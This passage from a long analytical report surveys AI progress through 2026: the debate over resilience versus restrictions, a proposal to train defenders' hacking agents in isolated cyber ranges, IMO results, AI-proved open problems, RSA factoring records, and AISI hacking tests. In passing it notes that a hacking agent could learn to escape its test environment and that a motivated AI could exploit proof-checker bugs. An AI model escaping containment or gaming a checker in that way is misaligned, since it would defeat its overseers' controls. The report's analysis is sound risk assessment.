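This is a good reply to anyone who would rely on restrictions alone, but it does not show that the defences will be ready in time. A short delay helps a great deal if a software company needs six weeks to write and distribute a patch, but hardly at all if a hospital needs three years to replace its scanners. Some of the slow work is also political. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that resilience requires Congress to allocate money and many agencies to cooperate, which the US government is not known for doing well. They think restrictions appeal to politicians partly because the president can impose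 them alone. The need for cooperation helps explain why resilience is neglected, but it is also a reason to doubt that a government will build it on schedule.

In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan answered the question of how prepared society is for catastrophic risks with "We have work to do but we're on track." Narayanan later complained, with Kapoor and Bommasani, that resilience is neglected, which is hard to reconcile with that answer.

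People who expect AI to improve itself raise a deeper objection. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* predicts that a self-improvement loop will begin within 2 to 10 years and produce models capable enough to overturn any argument about what AI can't do. If so, lessons from electrification would be little use. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI's share of AI research will more likely grow gradually, and that even unlimited progress in methods would not remove the delays in putting them to use.

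They have also made some predictions that can be tested sooner. The 2025 essay said that AI could not become much better than people at forecasting, because people are already close to the best achievable performance. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 critique, argues that the essay's predictions about forecasting and persuasion have already proved wrong or soon will. If they fail, it would be less plausible that AI will outclass people in only a few fields, but that would not directly show that institutions can't defend themselves.

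### Teaching defenders' agents to hack

Defenders have long paid people to break into their systems with permission. Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*, argue that they now need AI agents that can do the same. Their premises are mainly economic:

1. Skilled hackers are scarce. Attackers have therefore concentrated on a few valuable targets or used generic tools against many, and defenders have assumed that nobody can afford a tailored attack on every system.
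2. AI agents make tailored attacks cheap. An agent that usually fails can still make money if each attempt costs little and there are thousands of targets.
3. Safeguards inside models will not stop a determined attacker, who can alter an open-weight model or build one independently.
4. Looking for flaws does not tell defenders which of them attackers will use. To predict that on the same scale as an AI attacker, defenders need agents that carry out attacks too.

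The argument depends very little on high test scores. Among the results Zhuo and colleagues listed in February 2026, the best agents solved 55% of one set of capture-the-flag challenges, but only 28.9% of tasks that required them to demonstrate flaws in large software projects. The researchers did not expect agents to discover zero-days routinely, but thought that cheap, fast attacks of ordinary quality would be dangerous enough. Later results, such as the OpenAI models' success on AISI's harder range, make the danger from such attacks more plausible.

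The fourth premise is compatible with Mandia's complaint that AI already finds more flaws than people can fix. An agent that tests flaws in a safe copy of the system can show which ones an attacker could really exploit, which helps defenders decide what to repair first. It doesn't help an organisation that can't make the repairs.

Zhuo and colleagues would restrict access to these agents. They would grade each version by its measured ability and use the grade to decide where it may operate. Agents trained to attack would stay in audited cyber ranges, cut off from the public internet, with records that nobody can secretly alter. Developers would use what the agents learn to train separate models that can detect, explain and repair flaws but not attack, and would release only those. The organisations that build the agents would be responsible for much of this. A government that accepted the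 argument would presumably have to fund ranges for weaker defenders and make sure the audits were honest.

This plan is much more restrictive than leaving models alone, but it may still not be restrictive enough. Containment failed before the Hugging Face intrusion, and training an agent to break into computers also teaches it skills that could help it escape a test environment. Anyone who stole the agent could use it without having to train their own. Zhuo and colleagues criticise access controls on the grounds that restricted models can leak and that others can replicate them, but their own plan faces the same problem.

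Their answer is that attackers will develop these abilities anyway, so defenders can only choose whether to have them too. They acknowledge that keeping the agents in responsible hands is a significant challenge. Their argument holds if attackers are close behind. If attackers are far behind, a leak from a defensive programme could give them an ability they would not otherwise have had for some time, so the case for building the agent depends on how well it can be contained.

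Zhuo and colleagues also consider the objection that AI agents fail too often for criminals to rely on them. They reply that early phishing kits, ready-made tools for stealing passwords, were unreliable too but still made money. This seems right for criminals who attack many victims and can tolerate failures, but it is less convincing for a spy who must not be noticed.

### Staying ahead of rivals

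Sacks and others in the Trump administration base their case on international competition. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 presents AI as a race that the United States must win. It recommends removing rules that hold developers back, building data centres and power supplies faster, encouraging open-weight models and exporting American AI to allies. Supporters of light regulation argue that the country with the best AI will have large economic and military advantages, and that limits on American companies could let rivals catch up. Amodei shares the worry about rivals but would still give up some of the American lead for the sake of safety.

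People can hold this position and still accept the scores, because if AI can find flaws in an enemy's systems, that is a reason to have the best AI. Sacks, however, has doubted the predictions of runaway progress. In August 2025 he argued that the leading models were clustering at similar levels, when a self-improving model should have left the others behind. That was reasonable at the time, but he said it about a year before the acceleration that Amodei describes.

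The administration has not left the companies alone. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which Kapoor and Narayanan cite as a worrying example of government control, and in September 2026 Trump signed a voluntary accord with leading AI companies. The administration therefore accepts some role for government, and Sacks' charge of regulatory capture is an objection to particular rules and their sponsors.

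Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) makes a more specific argument about hacking. Booz Allen, an American government contractor, sells cybersecurity and AI services, so it stands to gain if the government follows its advice. It tested 18 American and Chinese models as attackers on a realistic company network and scored them from the network's logs. In the original round, only one model could carry out a complete attack, but 17 got into the network without human help.

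Booz Allen concludes that the United States needs "cyber overmatch", a lasting advantage that lets its defenders anticipate and respond faster than adversaries can attack. The company wants the government to speed up automated defence, continually measure the abilities of models from around the world, and put critical infrastructure on "a binding readiness clock". The last proposal would regulate power companies and other infrastructure operators rather than AI developers. Someone who favours light regulation of AI could therefore consistently support it, although the programme as a whole is not deregulation.

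An American lead over China in AI does not by itself protect American hospitals. Booz Allen's results suggest that useful attacking ability is already widespread, and a better American model would not take that ability away from attackers. A lead also does not prevent accidents at home, as the Hugging Face intrusion showed. Openly seeking a decisive advantage may also give rivals a reason to speed up their own AI development.

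Booz Allen replies that the advantage must include defence, and that human defenders cannot keep up with automated attacks. This is a strong argument for spending more on defence, but a much weaker one for leaving developers alone, since a government could fund better defences and also require companies to contain their agents. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a paper for the research organisation RAND, Jackson (2026) argues that resilience and risk management belong at the core of a competitive AI strategy. If national competition lasts a long time, avoiding serious accidents may help a country win.

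### Findings that would change these positions

Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat their tests of open-ended AI research regularly with better models. If expert reviewers began to accept the agents' papers, the forecast of rapid self-improvement would be much harder to dismiss. Evidence about attacks would bear more directly on resilience. If well-funded organisations used the best available models and installed patches promptly, but still kept losing to attackers with similar models, more spending of the same kind would be a poor response. The case against restrictions would also weaken if it took attackers years to obtain the strongest abilities, because that delay would give hospitals and power companies time to replace old equipment.

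Zhuo and colleagues would have to reconsider if agents trained to attack kept escaping from isolated ranges, or if thieves obtained them before defenders had benefited much. Their proposal would also lose much of its value if organisations that used such agents suffered as many break-ins as those that did not. That could happen if organisations have too few people to make repairs, and knowing what to repair first doesn't help enough.

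Supporters of national advantage would need to change their position if rivals kept matching American models within months regardless of US policy, since the overwhelming superiority they want would then be unattainable. Evidence that a modest waiting period or outside inspections barely reduced American companies' lead would undermine the case against those specific rules. A series of serious incidents caused by American companies' own agents would also undermine it, because staying ahead of rivals would not prevent such incidents.

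## Have AI systems passed the best human contestants in mathematics?

AI systems have matched the best human contestants at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), but they cannot outscore them because the best contestants earn the maximum of 42 points. The table compares the best AI score that a company announced each year with the human results.

| Year | Contestants | Gold cut-off | Best announced AI score | Contestants who scored higher |
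|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 609 | 29 | 28 | 58 (9.5%) |
| 2025 | 630 | 35 | 35 | 26 (4.1%) |
| 2026 | 666 | 29 | 42 | 0 |

Medals are a poor measure of this progress because the cut-offs change with the difficulty of the exam. According to the IMO's *Results*, 28 points would have won gold in 2021 but only bronze in 2022. The conditions also changed greatly from year to year.

### 2024: four problems in up to three days

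In 2024 Google DeepMind's systems solved four of the six problems and finished one point short of gold. The main system, AlphaProof, wrote its proofs in the formal language of the proof checker Lean, so people had to translate the problems into it first. AlphaProof also needed two to three days of computing, according to Popular Science's *Human teens beat AI at an international math competition*, while contestants had four and a half hours for each exam.

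An advantage of the formal language was that a proof's correctness did not depend on a marker's judgement. AlphaProof also solved an IMO problem that Evan Chen, who coaches the American team, rated 40 on a difficulty scale where 5 is easy by olympiad standards and 50 is "brutal".

### 2025: gold, in a tie for 27th place

In 2025, Google DeepMind and OpenAI stopped using the formal language and used general-purpose models that read the problems and wrote proofs in ordinary language. Both models solved the first five problems but failed on the sixth, scoring 35 points. DeepMind's model kept to the contest's time limit. Willison, in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, quotes OpenAI as saying that its model worked in two sessions of four and a half hours, with no tools or internet.

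Google DeepMind (2025) had IMO coordinators grade its model's proofs by the criteria they use for students, whereas OpenAI had three former IMO winners grade its model's proofs, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer*. The IMO had approached OpenAI about a version of the contest in Lean, but the company declined because it was working on reasoning in natural language, as Willison also reports.

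Some people close to the contest objected to how AI companies announced their results. *IMO 2025* (2025), a blog post, calls claims of official grading "misrepresentations at best", because consulting a couple of coordinators is very different from marking through channels that all the officials endorse. *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator* points out that the IMO publishes a student's mark even when it is zero. A company whose model does badly can keep quiet, so the announcements are a poor guide to how AI systems do on average. This casts little doubt on the 35 points, though, since the proofs were public and other people could check them.

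The two models scored 35 points, exactly the gold cut-off. According to a blog post shared by the Hacker News user ilreb, 46 contestants finished on that score, more than on any other. Since 72 contestants won gold, 26 must have scored higher, five of them with full marks. The two models therefore tied for 27th place, ahead of 558 contestants, or 89%.

Their pattern of marks, full marks on the first five problems and nothing on the sixth, was common too. Three of the six British contestants had the same pattern, according to the British Mathematical Olympiad's *IMO 2025 results* (2025). Only six contestants solved the sixth problem completely, and Willison notes that just 55 others got any points for it.

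This exam's uneven difficulty made it a poor test of progress. *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025), by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI, notes that Chen rated the five solved problems at 25 or below and the sixth at 50. No problem fell in between, where AlphaProof had succeeded the year before, so the contest could not show whether the general-purpose models had caught up with AlphaProof on hard problems. On the easiest problem, the models needed paragraphs of algebra to show that one of the lines must run along a side of a triangle, which a person can see from the picture.

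Epoch AI thinks the real advance was in reliability, because each company could submit only one solution per problem and the five proofs had no logical gaps. That is a fair reading, though a company could have made several attempts at a problem before choosing one to submit. *MathArena* (2025), a benchmark built from newly released contests, tested publicly available models on the same exam by having each model write 32 drafts of a solution and judge them against each other in a knockout tournament. Every model still scored below 40%.

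Huang and Yang, in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, then reached gold with public models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had come top in MathArena's test. Their procedure repeatedly checked and revised each proof, without retraining the models. A score in 2025 thus depended heavily on how much computing people used around the model and how cleverly they used it.

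### A programming contest that AI won outright

The International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC) is the top programming contest for university students. Teams of three share one computer for five hours, and the organisers test each program automatically. In the 2025 final, OpenAI's system solved all 12 problems and the best human team solved 11, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest* (2025).

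This result is stronger than the gold-level score at the IMO two months earlier, because no human team equalled it. But the margin was one problem, and a team with one shared computer has far less computing power than an AI company. The contest also tests programming, which only partly overlaps with mathematics.

### 2026: perfect scores

In July 2026, the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu (RedNote) announced perfect scores at the IMO for their respective systems, Celia and dots-note-3.0. Seven of the 666 human contestants also got full marks, according to *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*, an AFP report in The Standard. A perfect score tied with those seven and beat the other 659, or 98.9% of the field. The IMO's *Team Score Distribution* puts a score of 38 in 12th place, so four more contestants must have lost only one to three points.

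The companies received the problems only after the students had sat the exam, and had to submit their solutions within a set time. Xiaohongshu says that the rules prohibited human intervention and that the IMO's organisers graded the solutions. Chen (2026), in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*, reports that dots-note-3.0 is the lightest of the three models in its family.

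Huawei's entry is harder to compare with a student. 钟 (2026), in *华为小艺AI以满分42分摘得IMO 2026金牌，AI智能体首次满分攻克国际数学奥赛*, describes an agent that Huawei had optimised for contests. It translates each problem into a formal representation, goes back to check intermediate results, and uses outside tools for symbolic calculation and geometric drawing, whereas human contestants may not bring a calculator.

The most informative test took place outside the contest. Anthropic gave the 2026 problems to its model Claude Opus 5, without tools, and had it write four independent solutions to each. Three AI models graded the solutions, and all three judged all 24 correct. Human experts then marked one solution per problem, which Anthropic's testers had picked in advance, and gave each seven out of seven. Anthropic was grading its own product, with marking schemes that a model had drafted. One of the 24 solutions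 came from a rerun at a lower effort setting, after an earlier attempt had used up the output limit. Even so, 24 correct solutions are better evidence of dependable skill than one perfect paper, because a model that often made mistakes would be unlikely to get them all right.

Cline's *DeepSeek wins IMO Gold on 12 cents*, a blog post from a company that makes a coding agent, compares eight models on the same paper:

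- OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 42, at a cost of $3.23.
- Claude Fable 5 scored 41, at $17.20.
- DeepSeek V4 Flash, an open-weight model, scored 30, one point above the gold cut-off, at 12 cents.
- Qwen 3.6 35B A3B, the weakest model, scored 16, the same as the median human contestant.

Cline ran each model several times and kept its best score on each problem, which no student can do. The low prices leave out the runs it discarded. AI models also did the marking. DeepSeek's model cleared the gold cut-off by only one point, so it might well miss gold if it had to hand in its first attempt. Its 30 points would have earned silver in 2025, when the cut-off for gold was 35.

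### From a score to an ability

Contamination is less of a worry here than with most benchmarks, because the problems are new each year. The models had probably read many similar problems, but so had the contestants, who spend years practising on old papers. Contamination is slightly harder to rule out in the tests by Anthropic and Cline, which took place when solutions were already online. But neither company gave its models internet access, and Cline says the problems were too recent to be in the models' training data.

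Many professors would probably do worse than the top contestants without practice, because those contestants have trained for years for exactly this kind of paper. This weakens the complaint that AI has only beaten teenagers, although the age limit does exclude nearly every professional mathematician. The more important limit is on the subject, since the contest leaves out almost everything that mathematicians learn after school.

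Contestants also know that every problem is solvable, so they can abandon an approach that becomes too messy. This helps people and AI alike, so it doesn't undermine the comparison between them. But it does mean that contest results alone don't show that a system can do research. AI proofs of open problems are much more direct evidence of that.

The amount of computing used affects the comparison. A student works alone for nine hours, while a company can run many copies of a model and submit only the best draft. This was a good reason to deny that AI had competed on equal terms in 2024, when AlphaProof took days, but it was a much weaker one by 2026. Anthropic did not select the best of Claude Opus 5's solutions, and reran the model only when an attempt hit the limit of 256,000 tokens, a few hundred pages of text. Whether the competition was fair also hardly matters for policy, because someone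 who wants a problem solved cares about whether the system can solve it and what it costs.

The remaining doubt is whether the models were lucky, since an olympiad exam has only six problems. In 2025 the difficulty of those problems happened to suit the models. The perfect scores of 2026 are more convincing, because several models from different companies solved every problem on an exam hard enough that a contestant could win gold with 29 points. But their results are not independent, because they all faced the same six problems, and they might still fail on kinds of olympiad problem that the exam did not include.

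### What contests can still measure

The leading models therefore do far better than a typical IMO contestant, and do so cheaply, but they only match the best. The contest cannot show that they are better than the seven students who got everything right, because a model that barely solved all six problems would get the same 42 points as one that could have solved sixty. OpenAI's system did beat every human team at the ICPC, but it reached the maximum there too, so a stronger successor could not score higher.

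Contests can still show how quickly an ability becomes cheap and widely available. In July 2025, the gold-level scores came from models that the public could not yet use. A year later, an open-weight model could reach gold for a few cents, at least when given several tries. Recording how many of a model's repeated attempts are correct is also useful, because a user who cannot check a proof needs a model that is nearly always right.

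Testers need harder problems to see whether the best models are still improving. *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (Castelvecchi, 2026) reports that the best model solved six out of ten previously unseen problems in a set called First Proof, and that top mathematicians did better. That was in June 2026, a month before the perfect scores at the IMO.

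## Does skill in mathematics carry over to research and to other work?

Between May and December 2026, AI systems, some of them working with a mathematician, settled three famous open problems and one case of a fourth. These results are much better evidence of research ability than an olympiad score, but a proof about prime numbers gives governments little reason to restrain anyone. It matters more for governance whether the same systems are also good at work with larger consequences, especially AI research, where they could speed up the development of more capable models.

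### Four open problems

In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points on a plane can be exactly distance 1 apart. Points in a row give n − 1 such pairs, and a square grid gives about 2n. Erdős found a rescaled grid that does slightly better, and conjectured that no arrangement could do much better. OpenAI (2026) reports that one of its models disproved the conjecture in May. For infinitely many values of n, the proof constructs arrangements with at least n^(1+δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed number above zero. The mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014. Because δ is fixed, the new arrangements beat Erdős's grid by a factor that grows without limit as n increases.

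The general-purpose model produced this proof without being steered towards it, while OpenAI was testing the model on a collection of Erdős's problems. The proof used tools that experts in algebraic number theory knew well but had not suspected were relevant to points on a plane. A group of outside mathematicians checked the proof by hand and wrote a companion paper to explain it. One of them, Thomas Bloom, considered whether the proof had taught people anything new about the problem and answered with "a moderated yes".

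On 23 November Anthropic and OpenAI each published a proof of VP ≠ VNP, which the computer scientist Leslie Valiant conjectured in 1979. The conjecture concerns two formulas for a square table of numbers, the permanent and the determinant. To calculate the permanent, you pick one number from each row without using any column twice, multiply the numbers you picked, and add up the products for every possible way of picking. The determinant is the same sum, except that some of the products are subtracted. A table with 20 rows has more than two billion billion products. The determinant has a shortcut, but Naru News' *What is the VP ≠ VNP conjecture* (2026) explains that even with the best method known for the permanent, the work keeps doubling as the table grows.

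The new proofs show that the permanent has no such shortcut, at least for methods that only add and multiply. For more than 40 years, nobody had proved that a table with m rows needs more than about m² log m steps, according to *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. The proofs now show that the number of steps outgrows every fixed power of m. This does not settle P versus NP, the question of whether every problem whose answers are easy to check is also easy to solve, because ordinary computers can do more than add and multiply.

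People had little part in the work. *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* (Faisal, 2026) reports that an internal version of Claude found the proof, wrote the 70-page paper and translated the argument into about 73,000 lines of Lean, while Anthropic's researchers helped with the presentation. OpenAI's paper, which also came with a Lean proof, appeared less than four hours later. The two arguments share some ideas but differ at key steps (张, 2026, *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明*), so more than one company's model has this ability.

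The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, concerns how regularly the prime numbers are spread. Aaronson (2026) gives a simple version in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*. Suppose each whole number x had a probability of 1/ln(x) of being prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. The hypothesis is that the actual number of primes up to n differs from the expected number by not much more than the square root of n. For example, there are about 37.6 billion primes up to a trillion, and the hypothesis limits the difference to roughly a million.

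On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in 17 million lines of Lean, after working with Claude for months. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length a statement in which Alpöge describes combining two ideas in a simplified setting and then guiding the work to the right analogous setting. From there, Alpöge says, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

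The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of claims about AI, concludes in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* (2026) that current AI could not have proved the hypothesis alone, and that a truly general intelligence would not have needed a mathematician to guide it. Both points seem right, but they may not stay true for long. Claude failed when a member of Anthropic's staff set it the same problem in August. But it made progress on a related question, according to Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026). The hypothesis is a claim about all the nontrivial zeros of a certain function, and Claude raised the share proven to satisfy it from at least 41.6% to at least 67.2%. The full proof came about three months later.

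The fourth result came from Google DeepMind on 2 December. Ordinary whole numbers break down into primes in only one way, but this fails in some larger number systems. If you allow the square root of −5, for example, 6 equals both 2 × 3 and (1 + √−5) × (1 − √−5). Mathematicians use an object called the class group to measure how badly the rule fails in each system. In 1984 Henri Cohen and Hendrik Lenstra predicted the statistics of these groups. One of their predictions concerns the number systems known as imaginary quadratic fields. For any odd prime p, such as 3 or 5, the class groups of these fields should contain, on average, exactly 2 elements that cancel out when you combine p copies of the element.

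Mathematicians had proved this for the prime 3 by 1971, but they could not show that the average for 5 was even finite. 新智元's *谷歌隐藏版Gemini 4 攻破菲奖级数论难题！261页论文通过Lean验证* (2026) reports that DeepMind's agents proved that it is 2. The only human collaborator was the mathematician Carlo Pagano. The agents, which ran on an internal version of Gemini 4, also wrote the main theorems in Lean, and they passed its checker. Radar Digital's *DeepMind claims proof of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (2026) notes that DeepMind posted the papers before the code. The prediction remains open for 7 and all larger primes.

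### What a proof checker guarantees

Lean uses a small program called the kernel to check that a theorem, exactly as written in Lean's language, follows from a few standard axioms. A reader who trusts the kernel does not need to follow the proof, but does need to understand the statement being proved.

The mathematician Kevin Buzzard published four questions to ask about any AI-written Lean proof, eight days before Alpöge's release. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, summarises them:

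1. Does the formal statement mean the same as the informal one?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does it prove the theorem as stated?
4. Does it rely on a bug in the kernel?

Software can do most of the work of answering the last three questions, but only people can answer the first, because the answer depends on what mathematicians meant by a problem.

For the Riemann hypothesis, the statement was already in Mathlib, the shared library of mathematics in Lean, and specialists had vetted it. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), dozens of people compiled the code, and two separate tools confirmed that it proves Mathlib's version. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, records that all 175,187 modules compiled without errors and that two independently written kernels accepted the whole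 proof. Using several kernels matters because earlier bugs in Lean let people "prove" that 0 = 1, and Aaronson thinks a sufficiently motivated AI could exploit the remaining flaws. Two of the checkers come with proofs that they cannot accept a false proof.

The guarantee does not cover a written paper that accompanies the code. On 6 October OpenAI released 377 results in 722 papers, most of them from a single prompt each. About 42% of the papers had a Lean proof at the time, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*. Johan Commelin, who directs the organisation that maintains Mathlib, said that some of the Lean versions appeared to prove weaker statements than the papers did. Torres describes an article by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, who found that the Lean proof of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result does not correspond to the written one. In such a case the Lean theorem can be sound,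 but the paper needs to be checked separately.

Formal checking has a good record so far. Aaronson observed in November that no AI result with a Lean certificate had yet been retracted, while several without one had been. OpenAI withdrew three of its October papers within days because of a misplaced minus sign.

A list of solved problems also gives little indication of how often AI fails. In Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived*, Terence Tao spoke of "scattered successes among a big sea of unreported failures". The article also describes a project for which the number of problems attempted is known. In 2025 Tao and three colleagues tried DeepMind's AlphaEvolve system on 67 problems. It improved slightly on the best known result for 23, equalled it for 36 and fell short on eight. The number attempted is also known for First Proof, the set of unseen research problems on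 which top mathematicians still did better than AI in June. Scientific American called the models in that round useful but "deeply flawed" assistants.

AI may therefore be solving only the famous problems that happen to suit it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI who has long warned about superintelligence, replies in a passage Mowshowitz quotes that the Riemann hypothesis is different, because people had named it for decades as the result to watch for. This is a strong reply. When the announcement came, forecasters on the site Metaculus still didn't expect a proof until about 2035, so hardly anyone thought the problem suited AI. But the reply doesn't establish how often AI fails, which anyone who wants to use it for ordinary research needs to know.

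Lean also makes mathematics a special case. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the proof would fill about 60,000 pages, and Alpöge did not release a readable version. Mathematicians can still rely on the result because Lean checked it. No program could check a 60,000-page argument that a drug is safe or that a new AI model will follow instructions, so a regulator would have to either read it or ignore it.

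### From mathematics to breaking codes

Cryptography is the most direct link between mathematics and computer security. RSA, a widely used system, protects messages with a number that is the product of two large primes. The product can be public, but an attacker must find the primes to read the messages or forge the owner's digital signature. Longer numbers, measured in bits, are harder to factor.

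The public record for factoring one of the RSA challenge numbers stood at 829 bits from 2020 until September 2026, when it was broken twice in 16 days. Eric Lu of the coding company Cognition factored an 862-bit number with help from the company's agent Devin, and Stephen Weis of Anthropic then factored an 896-bit number with Claude. PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026) reports that the agents adapted existing open-source software to graphics processors, the chips that AI companies own in bulk, and ran it on machines that would otherwise have been idle. Weis concluded that 1024-bit keys are now vulnerable to many organisations with large numbers of such chips.

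In November Google DeepMind announced two weaknesses in 1024-bit RSA that its agents, guided by human experts, had found within weeks. One gets around older protections on digital signatures, and the other concerns factoring 1024-bit keys in bulk, according to Digg's *Google DeepMind announces AI-assisted research into two weaknesses in legacy 1024-bit RSA* (2026). These keys survive mostly in old systems, and the 2048-bit keys now in common use remain far beyond the reach of these attacks. Organisations therefore need to find and replace the old keys sooner than they had planned, though replacement won't always protect messages already intercepted and stored.

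None of this required mathematics on the level of the Riemann hypothesis. The factoring records came mainly from good engineering and a lot of hardware. Later in November, Google released six AI-written papers, including a theoretical advance in factoring that had no practical effect. Faisal (2026), in *Google's Cogentic AI Posts Six Math Proofs in a Day*, reports that people contributed nothing to the papers beyond the initial prompt. The factoring paper proves, without the unproven assumptions that earlier work needed, that a factoring method belongs to the same broad class of speed as the best one in use. But 杨 (2026), in *谷歌研究院发布6篇由AI完成的数学论文，包含数论、博弈论、图论*, points out that a constant in the formula for its running time is 105, compared with about 1.92 for the practical method, so it brings no speed-up on a real computer.

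An AI system that adapts software well may threaten old cryptographic keys more than one that proves deep results about them, so a theorem's importance is a poor measure of the danger to security. However, the same models increasingly do both, and a future proof could contain a method for breaking keys that is fast in practice.

### Paid work

There are two reasons to expect success in mathematics to extend to other work. In its announcement of the Erdős result, OpenAI argues that a model's ability to keep a complicated argument coherent and connect distant fields will also make it useful in biology, engineering and medicine. Yudkowsky claims instead that the training methods "should generalize" to anything that people can definitely test, including AI research. If he is right, AI could become excellent at AI research even if no mathematical skill carried over, because developers could train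 it on AI research directly.

The Remote Labor Index is one of the better tests of whether AI can do other work. Its tasks are freelance projects that clients paid for, and an AI's score is the share of projects on which evaluators judge its work at least as good as the professional's. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) found that the best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% in November 2026, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

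A sixteenfold rise in 13 months is strong evidence that AI is improving at more than mathematics and code. The projects were paid work for clients who wanted something they could use, and there is usually no answer key. But the best model still fell short of the professional on nearly three projects in five. Claude Opus 5.5 scored about 21% on the same comparison, falling short on about four projects in five, even though its predecessor, Opus 5, had solved every 2026 olympiad problem on all four attempts.

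The index also can't show why the scores rose. Training in mathematics may have helped, or the developers may have trained the models on more varied work, given them better tools or let them spend longer on each project. Both abilities improved in the same year, as you would expect if one carried over to the other or if developers worked hard on both.

### AI research

*Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (OpenAI, 2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks that OpenAI's own staff gave them and that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success rates ranged by type of task from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, which suggests that staff find the agents useful even though they complete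 fewer than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks without help.

The doubling is hard to interpret because researchers choose which tasks to give the agents. The figure exaggerates the improvement if researchers have learned which tasks suit the agents, and understates it if they have moved on to harder tasks as the agents got better. The agents scored low on serving code even though one can test whether code runs and how fast, so being easy to check evidently does not make a task easy for an agent.

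METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, had access to Anthropic's internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, and it attributes most of the speed-up to AI's help with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster, so readers have to rely on METR's judgement of the speed-up's size and cause.

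This estimate matters more for governance than any of the theorems because it concerns the feedback loop that Amodei and MIRI fear. It suggests that the loop has begun to have an effect while people still make the main decisions, but it does not show that the loop will keep getting faster. Once agents do everything else, limited computing power and the need for people to choose experiments and interpret results could limit its speed.

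### Is there a "growing chasm"?

These figures are all consistent with the growing gap that Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan see between verifiable and open-ended tasks. METR's estimate covers only well-specified tasks. OpenAI's tasks take a few hours, and a researcher has already decided that each is worth doing. Even a freelance project starts with a client who knows roughly what the result should be. In Kapoor and colleagues' tests of open-ended research, the agents also had to produce something that experts would find worth publishing, and they failed.

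There is certainly a gap, but it is less clear that it is growing. A single round of rejected papers cannot show a trend. The Remote Labor Index lies between the two kinds of task, since its projects have a brief but no automatic check, and AI has improved very fast on it. Percentages are also a poor way to measure the gap. Olympiad scores cannot rise above 100%, so the difference between them and the freelance scores has to shrink from now on, even if AI's lead in mathematics over its other work is growing.

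A better test would compare tasks that take people equally long. Testers could give each new generation of models two sets of month-long research projects, one in which a program can check the result and another in which the models have to choose their own question. Expert reviewers would judge the open-ended papers alongside papers by human researchers, without knowing which were which, and the testers would count every attempt. If success on the open-ended projects lagged further behind with each generation, Kapoor and colleagues would be right about the trend. If it stayed about a year behind success on the checkable projects, the gap would be only a delay. To find out whether practising mathematics itself affects other skills, a developer would have to train two copies of a model that differ only in how much mathematics they practise, and compare them on everything else.

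The case for slowing AI development does not depend entirely on the outcome. If METR is right, agents that are good mainly at the checkable parts of AI research have already roughly doubled the speed of progress at one leading company. If agents could also choose the right questions, that would remove one of the main remaining reasons to expect people to be able to follow that progress.

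## Do AI systems match human experts in hacking tests?

Most hacking tests have no field of human contestants like the one at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where students sit the same paper as the AI systems. Testers instead time a few experts on a task, or ask experts how long it would take, and then see whether a model can finish it. By this standard, the best models match human experts on self-contained exercises, and they can complete long attacks on small, undefended networks. Two models have also broken into a much better protected test network in every completed run, but there is no human result to compare with theirs.

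### Self-contained tasks

AISI sorts its hacking tasks into four levels by how much experience a human would need to do them. According to AISI, models completed just over 10% of apprentice-level tasks in early 2024. By late 2025 they completed half, and a model had completed an expert-level task for the first time. A few months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 71.4% of AISI's expert-level capture-the-flag challenges and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved 68.6%, compared with 52.4% for the earlier GPT-5.4, gentic.news reports.

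How long people take on a task is a better guide to its difficulty than years of experience, which are only a rough one. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* describes a set of tasks with such times. AISI timed human experts attempting over a third of the tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. Six of the tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt, and it solved the sixth once AISI removed the token limit.

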